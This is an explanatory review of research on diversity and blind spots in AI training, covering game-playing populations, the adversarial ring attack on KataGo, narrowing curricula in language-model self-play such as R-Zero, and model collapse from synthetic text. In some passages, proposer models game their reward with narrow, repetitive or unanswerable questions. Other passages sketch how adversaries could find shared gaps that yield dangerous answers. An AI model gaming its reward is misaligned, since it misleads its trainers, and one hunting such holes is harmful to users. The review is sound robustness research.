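The test games were Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. The players were very small neural networks. After training, strategies from all four methods played one another. The table shows the median results for the pursuers over 20 runs. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 is a win.

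| Method | Coverage of the kinds of challenge found | Score when the best pursuer in the set faces the hardest opponent | Best score any single pursuer guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 52% | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Pareto | 44% | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | 54% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Random | 55% | 0.49 | 0.13 |

The middle column of scores assumes that someone picks the right pursuer after seeing the opponent. Random selection had the highest coverage, but it typically left at least one opponent that none of its pursuers could beat. Ranking had slightly lower coverage, but for each opponent it typically had a pursuer that could beat it, although in about a quarter of runs it did no better than the other methods. Across the three games, picking opponents whose play looked different worked no better than picking them at random.

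The last column matters more for exploitability. Even the best single pursuer did very badly against at least one opponent, and no strategy in any of the three games was safe against every opponent. A varied set therefore helps only if the player can tell which member to use. An adversary who practises against a single fixed program doesn't have to make that choice, because it faces only one opponent.

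These test opponents also came from the same four methods. Nobody trained a new adversary against the finished sets, so the scores may overstate how well the sets would perform against an outsider.

### A team of chess players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues (2023) applied diversity to chess, a much larger game. They extended AlphaZero so that one network could play as a team of players, and rewarded the players for differing from one another. A planning method then chose which player to use.

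The team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as standard AlphaZero. The solved puzzles included positions associated with the physicist Roger Penrose, in which one side has far more pieces but can't get them past a blockade. People can see the blockade quickly, while chess programs tend to rate the side with more pieces as winning. Different players on the team also specialised in different openings, and choosing a suitable player for each opening gained 50 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 57% against standard AlphaZero.

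This is good evidence that diversity can correct some blind spots in a very strong program. As in the chase games, the benefit comes from having several players and choosing well between them. But the puzzles are mostly positions that people selected or composed, and an opponent may be unable to force them in a normal game. Neither the puzzle results nor the Elo gain measures how often an opponent trained to beat the team would win.

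A ring attack would be a hard test for such a team. If all the players shared KataGo's error, they would all forecast a high chance of winning, and choosing between them by their forecasts wouldn't help. If one player evaluated the ring correctly, its forecast would be the lowest, so the planning method would have to choose that player over teammates with higher forecasts.

### Has anyone tried this in Go?

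Nobody appears to have trained a diversity method at the scale of Go and then attacked the result with a freshly trained adversary. The measured drops in exploitability come from games such as Leduc poker and Goofspiel, where researchers can compute a best response or approximate one with little compute. The chess team is large enough but hasn't faced an adversary of this kind. Czempin and Gleave did train new adversaries against populations, but only in small games and without a diversity method.

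One likely reason is the amount of computation required. Each new member in PSRO is an approximate best response, and training eight responses with as much computation as the original ring adversary used would take more than the whole training of the KataGo network it attacked. Global PSRO would need many candidates for every member it adds, although training them as a single shared network saves computation.

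A smaller trial might build on Tseng's nine rounds of attack and defence, which resemble PSRO with a single defender. Those rounds had no diversity term, and the adversaries kept returning to rings. Rewarding each new adversary for reaching positions that earlier ones didn't might have exposed other weaknesses sooner, or it might have produced adversaries that lose in new ways.

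## What do language models leave out when they set their own exercises?

The exercises a language model sets itself can cover anything it can put into words, whereas the rules of a game fix which situations can occur, even if no player ever reaches most of them. The range of the model's practice therefore depends on what it tends to write and what its training rewards. In 2026, researchers began to measure how much that range shrinks during training.

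### Who writes the exercises and who marks them

In Absolute Zero, one model writes short programs and answers questions about them, and a Python interpreter supplies the right answers. The model starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For most exercises, its prompt includes a few of its earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. When Zhao and colleagues removed the earlier exercises, the model's average on maths tests fell from 38.4% to 33.1%.

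The interpreter also limits which programs can become exercises. It runs each program twice and rejects those whose outputs differ, because a program with random results has no single right answer. It also rejects programs that use certain system packages. The solver therefore never practises on either kind, however varied the proposer's ideas are.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without an interpreter, so their proposer can write ordinary maths questions. The proposer and solver start as two copies of the same model and train in turns. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If $p$ is the share of answers that match the key, the proposer earns

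$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

This value is 1 when five of the ten answers match, 0.6 when seven match, and 0 when all ten match. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched.

The reward is highest when the solver seems to succeed half the time, but $p$ measures agreement rather than correctness. The solver's most common answer to each question serves as the answer key. In each iteration, the proposer trains first and then the solver. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of the first three iterations and compared the keys with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they assumed was always right. By that standard, the share of correct keys fell from 79% after the first iteration to 63% after the third, as the questions got harder.

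Both systems are advertised as using "zero data", but they start from models already trained on large amounts of human text. Other researchers have extended the design to new kinds of exercise. *LongZero* (2026) applies it to reasoning over long texts. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that draws a picture for each question. Its solver trains on pictures that a program can draw, which probably leaves out most of what a photograph can show.

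### Why the reward ignores coverage

Suppose there are 100 families of maths problems, and a proposer writes 1,000 problems, all about dividing polynomials. It picks the polynomials so that exactly half of the solver's answers to each problem match the key. Every problem earns a reward of 1, so the average is also 1.

A second proposer writes ten problems from each family, but it can judge the difficulty well in only 20 of the families. In 40 others the solver agrees with its key eight times in ten, which earns 0.4, and in the remaining 40 it always agrees, which earns 0. The average reward is

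$$0.2\times1+0.4\times0.4+0.4\times0=0.36$$

Training therefore favours the narrow proposer. Even if the broad proposer learned to estimate difficulty perfectly in all 100 families, it would only match the narrow one's reward. The same is true of Absolute Zero, because its reward also depends only on how often the solver succeeds.

In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues penalize repetition, which they measure by how many words and phrases questions share. The program groups similar questions within a batch and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward. If all 128 questions in a batch fall into one group, the penalty is 1 and none of them receives any reward. But if the proposer words the questions differently enough that each forms its own group, the penalty is only 1/128, or less than 0.01. The program also compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat the same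 questions in the next batch.

The narrow proposer can keep earning reward without moving to new topics. As the solver practises dividing polynomials, its answers agree more often and the reward falls, but the proposer can then use harder polynomials or return to an older topic that the solver has partly forgotten. In R-Zero it can also write questions with no right answer, since the solver may keep giving different answers to those. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with games. A Go program has to improve to remain a difficult opponent for an improving copy, because the rules decide who wins. R-Zero has no such check on whether a question is hard or merely confusing.

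Rules that require novelty can fail in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues tried requiring some new programs to build on old ones, to make the exercises steadily harder, but the proposer often wrote a program that simply returned the old program's result. They also tried rewarding the proposer for programs whose text differed from the examples it had seen, and for inputs and outputs that had rarely appeared before. Neither reward significantly changed performance.

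### How narrow do the exercises become?

The most direct count comes from *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026). Mishra used an embedding model to turn each of about 12,500 problems from MATH, a public collection of competition problems, into a list of numbers, so that problems with similar content got similar lists. A standard algorithm then sorted the problems into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics. New questions go into the nearest cluster.

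| Who wrote the questions | Topics used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten commonest topics |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, before this training | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero's proposer | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism's proposer (Mishra's remedy) | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training narrowed the range of questions the model wrote. One cluster received 951 questions, nearly 50 times the cluster average and close to 40% of all questions.

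Almost all the questions in that cluster follow one template. A typical one asks for the smallest $n$ such that $x^n+x^{n-1}+\dots+x+1$ is divisible by $x^2+x+1$, and another replaces the divisor with $x^4+1$. The same idea solves both, since $n+1$ must be a multiple of 3 in the first and of 8 in the second, so the answers are 2 and 7. Another of Mishra's examples asks for the smallest $n$ such that $x^n+1$ is divisible by $x^2+x+1$. No such $n$ exists, because the remainder is always 2, $x+1$ or $-x$. A question like this can still earn the full reward if the solver gives the same wrong answer half the time.

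Questions that look quite different can also give a solver the same practice, which *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) calls a "diversity illusion". In one of its examples, $n$, $n+1$ and $n+2$ must be divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Two others use the divisors 5, 7 and 11, and 3, 5 and 7. The smallest answers are 3, 20 and 54, but the method is the same. Three more questions ask, in slightly different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels together.

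To measure this kind of repetition, Li and colleagues found the three most similar earlier questions for each new one and asked GPT-4o whether it repeated any of them. The share of repeats among R-Zero's questions rose from 71% to 84% during training. The exact percentages depend heavily on GPT-4o's instructions, which were to count questions that use the same core method as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The share would also probably rise somewhat with any proposer, because there are more earlier questions to match as the archive grows. But with Li and colleagues' own method it fell from 59% to 53%, so the growing archive doesn't explain the whole rise.

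Narrowing can begin very early. Dineen and colleagues trained a version of R-Zero for five iterations and found that nearly all the decline came between the first and the second. In that step, average solver accuracy on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter model. R-Zero keeps only questions with solver accuracy between 0.3 and 0.7, so the average question had become too easy to use. By the end, 6.4% of the larger model's questions fell within that range.

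Two common measures of variety stayed flat while this happened: the overlap in wording between questions, and the share of questions that differed clearly from all those in earlier iterations. The change did show up in the randomness of the proposer's choices, in an estimate of how much a model could learn from the questions, and in the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. (Identical questions score 1, and a set split evenly between two unrelated kinds scores 2.)

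### Three remedies

Li and colleagues try to base the repetition penalty on the skill a question requires. Their program translates each question into a short Python solution, replacing names like "rabbits" with neutral symbols, and compares the solutions instead of the questions. It also keeps an archive of questions from all earlier iterations. The proposer loses reward if a new question closely resembles any single archived question or resembles the archive as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's practice.

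Mishra's method, Prism, pays more for questions in neglected topics. The proposer earns

$$g(p)\left(1+5e^{-n_c/\bar n}\right)$$

where $g(p)$ is a reward for suitable difficulty, $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the topic, and $\bar n$ is the average count over all 128 topics. For a question of ideal difficulty $g(p)$ is 1. The question then earns 6 in a topic that the proposer has never used, 2.84 in one with an average count, and almost exactly 1 in a topic with 50 times the average. If the question is much too easy or too hard, $g(p)$ is 0, so a rare topic alone earns nothing.

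Dineen and colleagues change how the proposer writes rather than how it is rewarded. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word. For each batch, they block a random 15% or 25% of the tokens, apart from a few that the format requires. If the proposer has come to rely on one phrase, part of that phrase will often be blocked, and the proposer can't learn a fixed substitute because the blocked tokens keep changing. The alternative of making the proposer's choices more random failed during the first iteration because the proposer couldn't write enough valid questions.

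The table shows average scores on maths tests, which range from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to competition papers (AMC and the harder AIME). The three studies tested their models differently, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Remedy | Model size, in parameters | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | 4 billion | 49.1% | 52.6% |
| R-Diverse | 8 billion | 54.7% | 56.5% |
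| Prism | 4 billion | 49.9% | 52.5% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% blocked | 4 billion | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% blocked | 8 billion | 39.4% | 43.8% |

R-Diverse's scores come after five iterations of training, while the R-Zero scores beside them come after three, when R-Zero was near its best. After three iterations each, R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. Its main advantage is that it kept improving, while R-Zero's smaller model had fallen back to 42.9% by the fifth iteration, about where it started. Some of R-Diverse's gain comes from practising old questions, and its average was 1.4 points lower without them.

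Prism scored higher than R-Zero on all seven tests, including by 4.0 points on AMC and 3.7 on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate problems. But some of the gains were small. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the 1.4-point gain is seven more correct answers, which could be chance. When the 5 in the reward formula was changed to 1 or 8, Prism did slightly worse than R-Zero on that test. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under matching conditions, but on all seven tests they are identical, to two decimal places, to the scores Huang and colleagues published. If they are the published scores, differences in the training set-up could explain part of the gap.

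The best setting for vocabulary dropout depended on model size. Blocking 25% of tokens helped the larger model most but reduced the smaller one's average to 36.5%. The larger model's biggest gain was on AMC, from 40.8% (standard error 7.7 points) to 51.7%.

Dineen and colleagues also ran the best test of whether the questions themselves were better. They took the last set of questions from each of the larger model's runs, kept those whose answers another model independently confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The fresh model averaged 30.1% before training, 38.2% after training on ordinary R-Zero questions, and 41.3% after training on the dropout questions. Most of the difference between the two sets came from AMC and Minerva Math, and the model trained on ordinary questions did slightly better on olympiad problems. Because the answers were independently checked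 and the solver was new, the gain can't come from a quirk of how the original proposer and solver interacted.

In the smaller model's runs, blocking tokens increased variety even among questions with correct answers, which the researchers had another model pick out. There were 269 such questions with dropout and 275 without, and the Vendi score was 7.1 higher with dropout, so neither faulty questions nor a larger sample explains the extra variety.

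Of the three studies, only Mishra's counts coverage against an outside list of topics. Its result for Prism is weaker than it looks, because Prism rewards the proposer for spreading its questions over the same 128 clusters that the evaluation counts. A different way of sorting the questions might show a smaller improvement. R-Zero's fall from 89 topics to 65 doesn't have this problem, since R-Zero never used the clusters in training. Li and colleagues measured repetition, and Dineen and colleagues measured variety, but even a varied set of questions can leave out a whole topic.

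### Bringing in outside material

A proposer can also write questions from outside documents, as in *SPICE* (2025), which uses a large collection of them. This is meant to reduce invented facts and to address the problem that a proposer and solver built from the same model know the same things. The range of exercises then depends on the collection as well as on the model.

*SPICE* reports better results than self-play without documents on both maths and general reasoning tests. The advantage is small in Mishra's comparison of 4-billion-parameter models, where SPICE averages 50.6% over seven maths tests and R-Zero averages 49.9%. The whole lead comes from AIME 2025, where SPICE scored 19.1% and R-Zero 9.6%, a difference of about three problems on a 30-problem exam. Documents may help more with questions that need wide knowledge. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by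 searching, attributes earlier systems' poor results on open-domain questions partly to a lack of diverse data. Mishra didn't count SPICE's topics, so these comparisons don't show how much of the missing range the documents restored.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that outside examples widen the range of what a model writes. In its experiment, several models were asked for 1,000 questions or requests each. The highest Vendi score was 12.0 without starting examples and 29.1 when the prompts included examples drawn from a whole set of 175. The examples themselves scored 20.0. Methods that expanded a few examples, or rewrote a single one repeatedly, stayed closer to the variety of the original set. The experiment tested prompting, so it doesn't show whether the extra range would survive training that rewards only difficulty.

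A wider starting set also does not always produce a better solver. Zhao and colleagues began Absolute Zero's training with programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, instead of the model's own programs. The model did better on coding tests at first, but it levelled off at about the same score as when it started from its own programs, and it did worse on maths. The proposer kept adding its own programs during training, so the LeetCode programs made up a shrinking share of the collection.

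Checking answers with an outside tool doesn't ensure that the exercises are varied. A Python interpreter prevents the solver from learning wrong answers, as R-Zero's solver can, but it would accept 1,000 versions of one exercise as readily as 1,000 different ones. It can also narrow the curriculum, because exercises it can't check never reach the solver. A survey by Yu and colleagues found that most research on self-play for language models dealt with subjects such as maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. An interpreter can't check creative writing or scientific hypotheses, so self-play systems mostly leave them out from the start.

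### Do the missing exercises leave holes?

These studies show that R-Zero's practice becomes narrower and that wider practice often goes with better test scores, but none of them trains an adversary to find the exercises that a proposer leaves out. They are weaker evidence of a hole than the attacks on KataGo, in which an opponent repeatedly set up a particular kind of position and won.

In one respect, a language model is easier to attack than a Go program. A Go adversary has to steer the game towards a ring, and the opponent's moves may get in the way, whereas a language model's user can type the question directly, so any unpractised type of question that the model handles badly is already a hole.

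But a model doesn't need to practise everything it can do. Absolute Zero trains models only on programs, yet Zhao and colleagues report that it raised the maths averages of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. R-Zero trains only on maths, and its 4-billion-parameter model went from 26.3% to 31.2% on tests of general reasoning. All these models were first trained on human text that covers many other subjects. A topic missing from the exercises may therefore be one the model already handles well, or one that improves through practice on something else.

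The gains don't extend to every test, however. The larger solver that Dineen and colleagues trained with vocabulary dropout beat the ordinary R-Zero solver by 10.1 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 64.6%, compared with 69.1% for the ordinary solver and 66.1% for the untrained model. Training on more varied maths questions coincided with this loss, but one test on one model isn't enough to say why.

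Scores may stop rising because practice is too narrow or because some answer keys are wrong. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong keys explain everything, because their smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its keys were right, while a larger one was still improving when only 49% were. They suggest that a loss of diversity may also contribute. Forgetting is another possible cause and would explain why R-Diverse benefits from old questions. A falling average doesn't show which cause is responsible, and the average can stay steady even if the model gets worse at one topic.

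It would be fairly easy to look for such topics. Mishra's clusters come from public problems with known answers, and R-Zero's proposer left 63 of the 128 unused. Researchers could give the untrained model and the R-Zero solver fresh problems from every cluster, then compare the solver's gains in the topics its proposer used with its gains in the others. If the solver improved just as much in the unused topics, the narrowing would matter less than it seems. If the solver got worse in some of them, those would be good places to look for holes.

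An adversary, perhaps a separate model, could search beyond a fixed list. It could be rewarded for each question with a confirmed answer that the trained solver gets wrong but another model of similar strength gets right. Requiring the other model to succeed would stop the adversary from collecting questions that are simply too hard. A different base model would be best for the adversary, since Yu and colleagues found that models working without examples write markedly different ranges of questions. A copy of the solver's proposer would be more likely to leave out the same things.

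## What disappears when models learn from model-written text?

A model that trains on narrow exercises it generates can still rely on what it learned earlier from human writing. That protection weakens if its pretraining text also comes from other models, because that text may already lack rare facts, words and styles.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent statement of this worry. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, models lose information about rare content. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Late collapse would be easy to notice, but a model in early collapse could still do well on ordinary tests.

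### How rare content goes missing

Suppose one kind of statement makes up 1 in every 1,000 statements in human writing, and a model that has learned this perfectly writes 1,000 statements to train its successor. The chance that none of them is of this kind is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If the successor learns only by counting what is in the sample, it gives a missing statement a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later generation can write that statement. If the statement does appear, its share of the sample becomes its probability in the next round, where it can still vanish. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. In the runs where it survives, it tends to become more common, so its average share over many runs stays at 1 in 1,000. Shumailov and colleagues prove that this process ends with only one kind of statement left.

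Larger samples are less likely to miss rare statements. If a sample grows from 1,000 statements to 10,000, the chance of missing a kind of statement with a share of 1 in 1,000 falls from about 37% to about 1 in 22,000. Large language models train on trillions of words, so chance alone removes only extremely rare content, but there may be a lot of it. Suppose 100 kinds of statement each have a share of 1 in 1,000 and together make up a tenth of all writing. A sample of 1,000 statements leaves out about 37 of these kinds, but the others still make up about a tenth of the sample, so measuring only the total share of rare statements would not reveal the loss.

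Actual language models may lose less or more content than the model in this example. They do more than count, so they can combine things they have learned into a statement that was missing from their training text. But a network may be unable to represent some content, or its training may favour common patterns. Developers also often set models to pick likely words more often than the learned probabilities warrant, which removes more rare content from each round of generated text.

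Shumailov's team tested the process on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, their scores got 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

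By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations mostly produced text that the first model would have given a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the experiment probably lost rare content faster than it would have with random sampling.

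### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Developers don't delete their old data whenever they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained sequences of small language models on simple stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, later models predicted the original kind of story less and less well. When the new stories joined all the earlier ones, later models did as well as the first or better. Replacing the old stories with a larger batch of new ones only slowed the decline, so the benefit didn't come just from having more text. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this experiment tests the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

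They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation's data contain a fresh random error. If the new data replace the old, the whole error passes to the next model. If all the data accumulate in equal batches, the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the total, so its error shifts the fit by about $1/i$ and adds about $1/i^2$ to the squared error. These additions total at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The table shows the approximate total, counting the error from fitting the original data once as 1.

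| Generations | New data replace old | Larger and larger batches replace old | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. In another experiment, researchers trained image models on photographs of faces and let the data accumulate. The generated faces still varied in major ways but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. This is an impression from looking at samples, but it illustrates what early collapse would look like even when developers keep all the original data.

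Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion about mixed data. They also studied regression, but with a synthetic source that follows a slightly different rule from the real one. Part of the resulting error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With enough data, this part is approximately

$$\zeta \approx p^2 D$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share of the data and $D$ measures how far the synthetic rule is from the real one. They report that even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop more data from helping. However, the same formula makes the lasting error at 1% only one ten-thousandth of the error with purely synthetic data. At 50% it is a quarter. So a small synthetic share does set a limit, but the limit may be too low to matter in practice.

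These results are compatible because Gerstgrasser's team asked whether errors keep growing over generations, while Dohmatob's asked whether more data keep reducing them. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also finds, in theory and in small language models, that mixed training leaves a lasting error. Training on the synthetic data first and then the real data can reduce this error.

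Much of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. They expect that average performance won't collapse as long as training still includes real data, but that models will lose some rare content. They consider it unclear how much and how quickly. For the simple counting process, they show that the number of generations until only one kind of statement is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the data, a measure of variety. With a dataset the size of the public web, that number would be in the trillions. This is reassuring about late collapse, but the rare statement in the earlier example has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

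By 2026, some researchers were studying which content goes missing rather than average error. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained small image models for six rounds on pictures of clothing and accessories, with 128 training examples per round. Each round mixed real pictures with pictures from the previous model, some of which the researchers had deliberately distorted. After the last round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had caused the classifier to label other pictures as bags, while moving typical bags away from the centre of their category. With so few training examples, the 57% figure is weak evidence about large language models, but the experiment does show that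 a category can keep its numbers while its most typical members become rarer.

### How developers write and select synthetic text

Many developers now base synthetic text on human sources instead of having a model write from scratch. They commonly have a model rephrase web pages. People chose the subjects of those pages, and the model that rewrites them is usually not the one being trained, so this isn't strictly a self-generated curriculum. The rewriting model may still remove rare content, such as unusual wording or details.

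Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare kinds of text. Their synthetic text consisted of rewritten web pages and textbook chapters that a model composed from outlines based on web text. They tested how well the trained models predicted held-out text from a range of sources:

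- With a third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text, models reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than with web text alone, given enough data.
- Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text.
- Textbook chapters alone were clearly worse than web text, and so was a mixture containing two-thirds textbook chapters.
- A mixture with one-third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

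Model-written text apparently does less harm when it stays close to a human source. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text. Words that were common in the tests but rare or missing in training, such as the Danish "hvor" and the Turkish "dön", raised the models' error. But the web text had gaps too, and its wider vocabulary didn't make it the best training set. Kang and colleagues studied a single generation, so their results don't show what happens when models rewrite one another's rewrites.

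A larger teacher model does not always write better training text. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and was worse at one style of rewriting. A teacher model may have learned a rare fact that never appears in the text it generates for the student model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which small models trained on a larger model's output often lacked rare knowledge.

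Filtering improves the average quality of synthetic text, but it only removes material. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of ordinary text and 70% of unusual text, and each model reproduces the filtered text faithfully. Relative to ordinary text, unusual text becomes about 26% less common with each generation and nearly 80% less common after five. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that filters meant to catch synthetic text may also remove authentic writing in uncommon forms of language, which would hurt communities that already have little text.

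Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. Checking catches wrong answers, but a collection of correct answers can still leave out whole subjects, including when a model sets its own exercises.

Synthetic text can also add content that is scarce in the original data. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes about 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in Indian languages and on Indian topics. This works when developers know what is missing, but a gap that nobody has noticed is harder to correct. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) found that model-written conversations between children and adults used much the same words as real ones but far too few of the broken, messy sentences of actual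 speech, which a check of vocabulary alone would have missed.

### Models trained largely on synthetic text

Developers now routinely train models on synthetic text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists the developers of Kimi and Grok among those that have invested heavily in rephrased text, and notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. Developers less often publish how much of their training text is synthetic.

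Trinity Large is an exception. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. It was trained on more than 17 trillion tokens, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* page. VentureBeat reports that more than 8 trillion of these, nearly half, were synthetic and were made by rewriting sources such as blogs and Wikipedia articles in fewer words. The aim was to help the model reason about the information instead of memorising exact wording. Condensing a page means leaving something out, and minor details are the obvious candidates.

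Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives clearer evidence of uneven weaknesses. In its experiments, extra passes over the same synthetic text helped more than fresh web text on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. But models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge and made up more false information. One would expect this if synthetic text teaches reasoning well but contains too few facts, although the experiment didn't measure which facts were missing.

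*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the training text was synthetic. Above 20%, the effect depended strongly on the task. An average loss of 3% could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few areas.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, looked for losses in particular skills. Their set-up is closer to a self-generated curriculum, because the model writes its own new questions. A stronger outside model checks the answers, and all the earlier data stay in the training set. They used a method from educational testing to estimate, from a model's right and wrong answers, which skills it had mastered.

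For one 8-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems, this training strengthened some skills that were already good, such as handling money, and weakened some that were already poor, including algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a "polarization of competence". The evidence is suggestive, because they show only a selection of skills and rely on skill estimates, which are less direct than test scores. The pattern is still worrying, because weak skills that get weaker could become holes, and it appeared even though an outside model had checked the answers.

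Their remedy has the model write questions about its weakest skills, then keeps those on which its plausible answers disagree moderately. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on four tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% when the model wrote questions without this guidance. The method finds weak skills from the model's mistakes on its existing training questions, so it would miss any weak skill that none of those questions requires.

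### Do different models leave out the same things?

If many models learn from text written by the same few models, they may end up with the same gaps. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 language models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which scores answers with similar content close to 1. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from different companies both began a description of a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

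Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data and shared sources of training data as possible causes, but they couldn't test either because companies keep their training details private.

The measurements are also open to question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and such answers are bound to differ. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

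They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest included 36 other comparisons, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. So content that a model rarely writes isn't necessarily lost, because a user can still ask for it. But if developers train the next model on answers to the ordinary prompt, about 80% of those examples will compare time to a river, and the rarest comparisons may be missing entirely.

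Similar writing doesn't prove that models fail on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares their errors directly. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. This isn't strong evidence of a shared weakness, because the measure makes high correlations likely. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and all the models face the same outcomes. If two forecasters independently pick random probabilities between 10% and 90%, and half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of about 0.82.

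*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models can fail together more often than expected simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are easy enough that neither model misses them, and each model independently gets 60% of the others right, that figure rises to 76%.

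An adversary can exploit a shared failure whatever its cause. Suppose someone finds a question that gets a dangerous answer from one of ten models. If each of the other nine has an independent 5% chance of the same fault, the question will work on an average of 0.45 more models. If all ten learned from text that omits the same warning, it may work on all of them. Models can also share a weakness without sharing training data, since the ring attack fooled several independently trained Go programs. None of these studies of language models shows that synthetic text has created a shared weakness.

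### When does missing text become a hole?

A model that no longer draws faces with glasses has lost variety, but probably nobody can exploit that loss. Users can ask a language model about anything, so missing content matters when it makes the model answer badly. For example, a gap on one rare drug interaction would barely change a model's average score on medical questions, but a user who knew about the gap could ask about it every time.

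Such a gap could also be easier to find than the ring attack was. An adversary could compare old human writing with what current models write, list the subjects that have become much rarer, and question a model about each. Many of these questions would reveal no gap, because the model can look some facts up or work them out from related knowledge.

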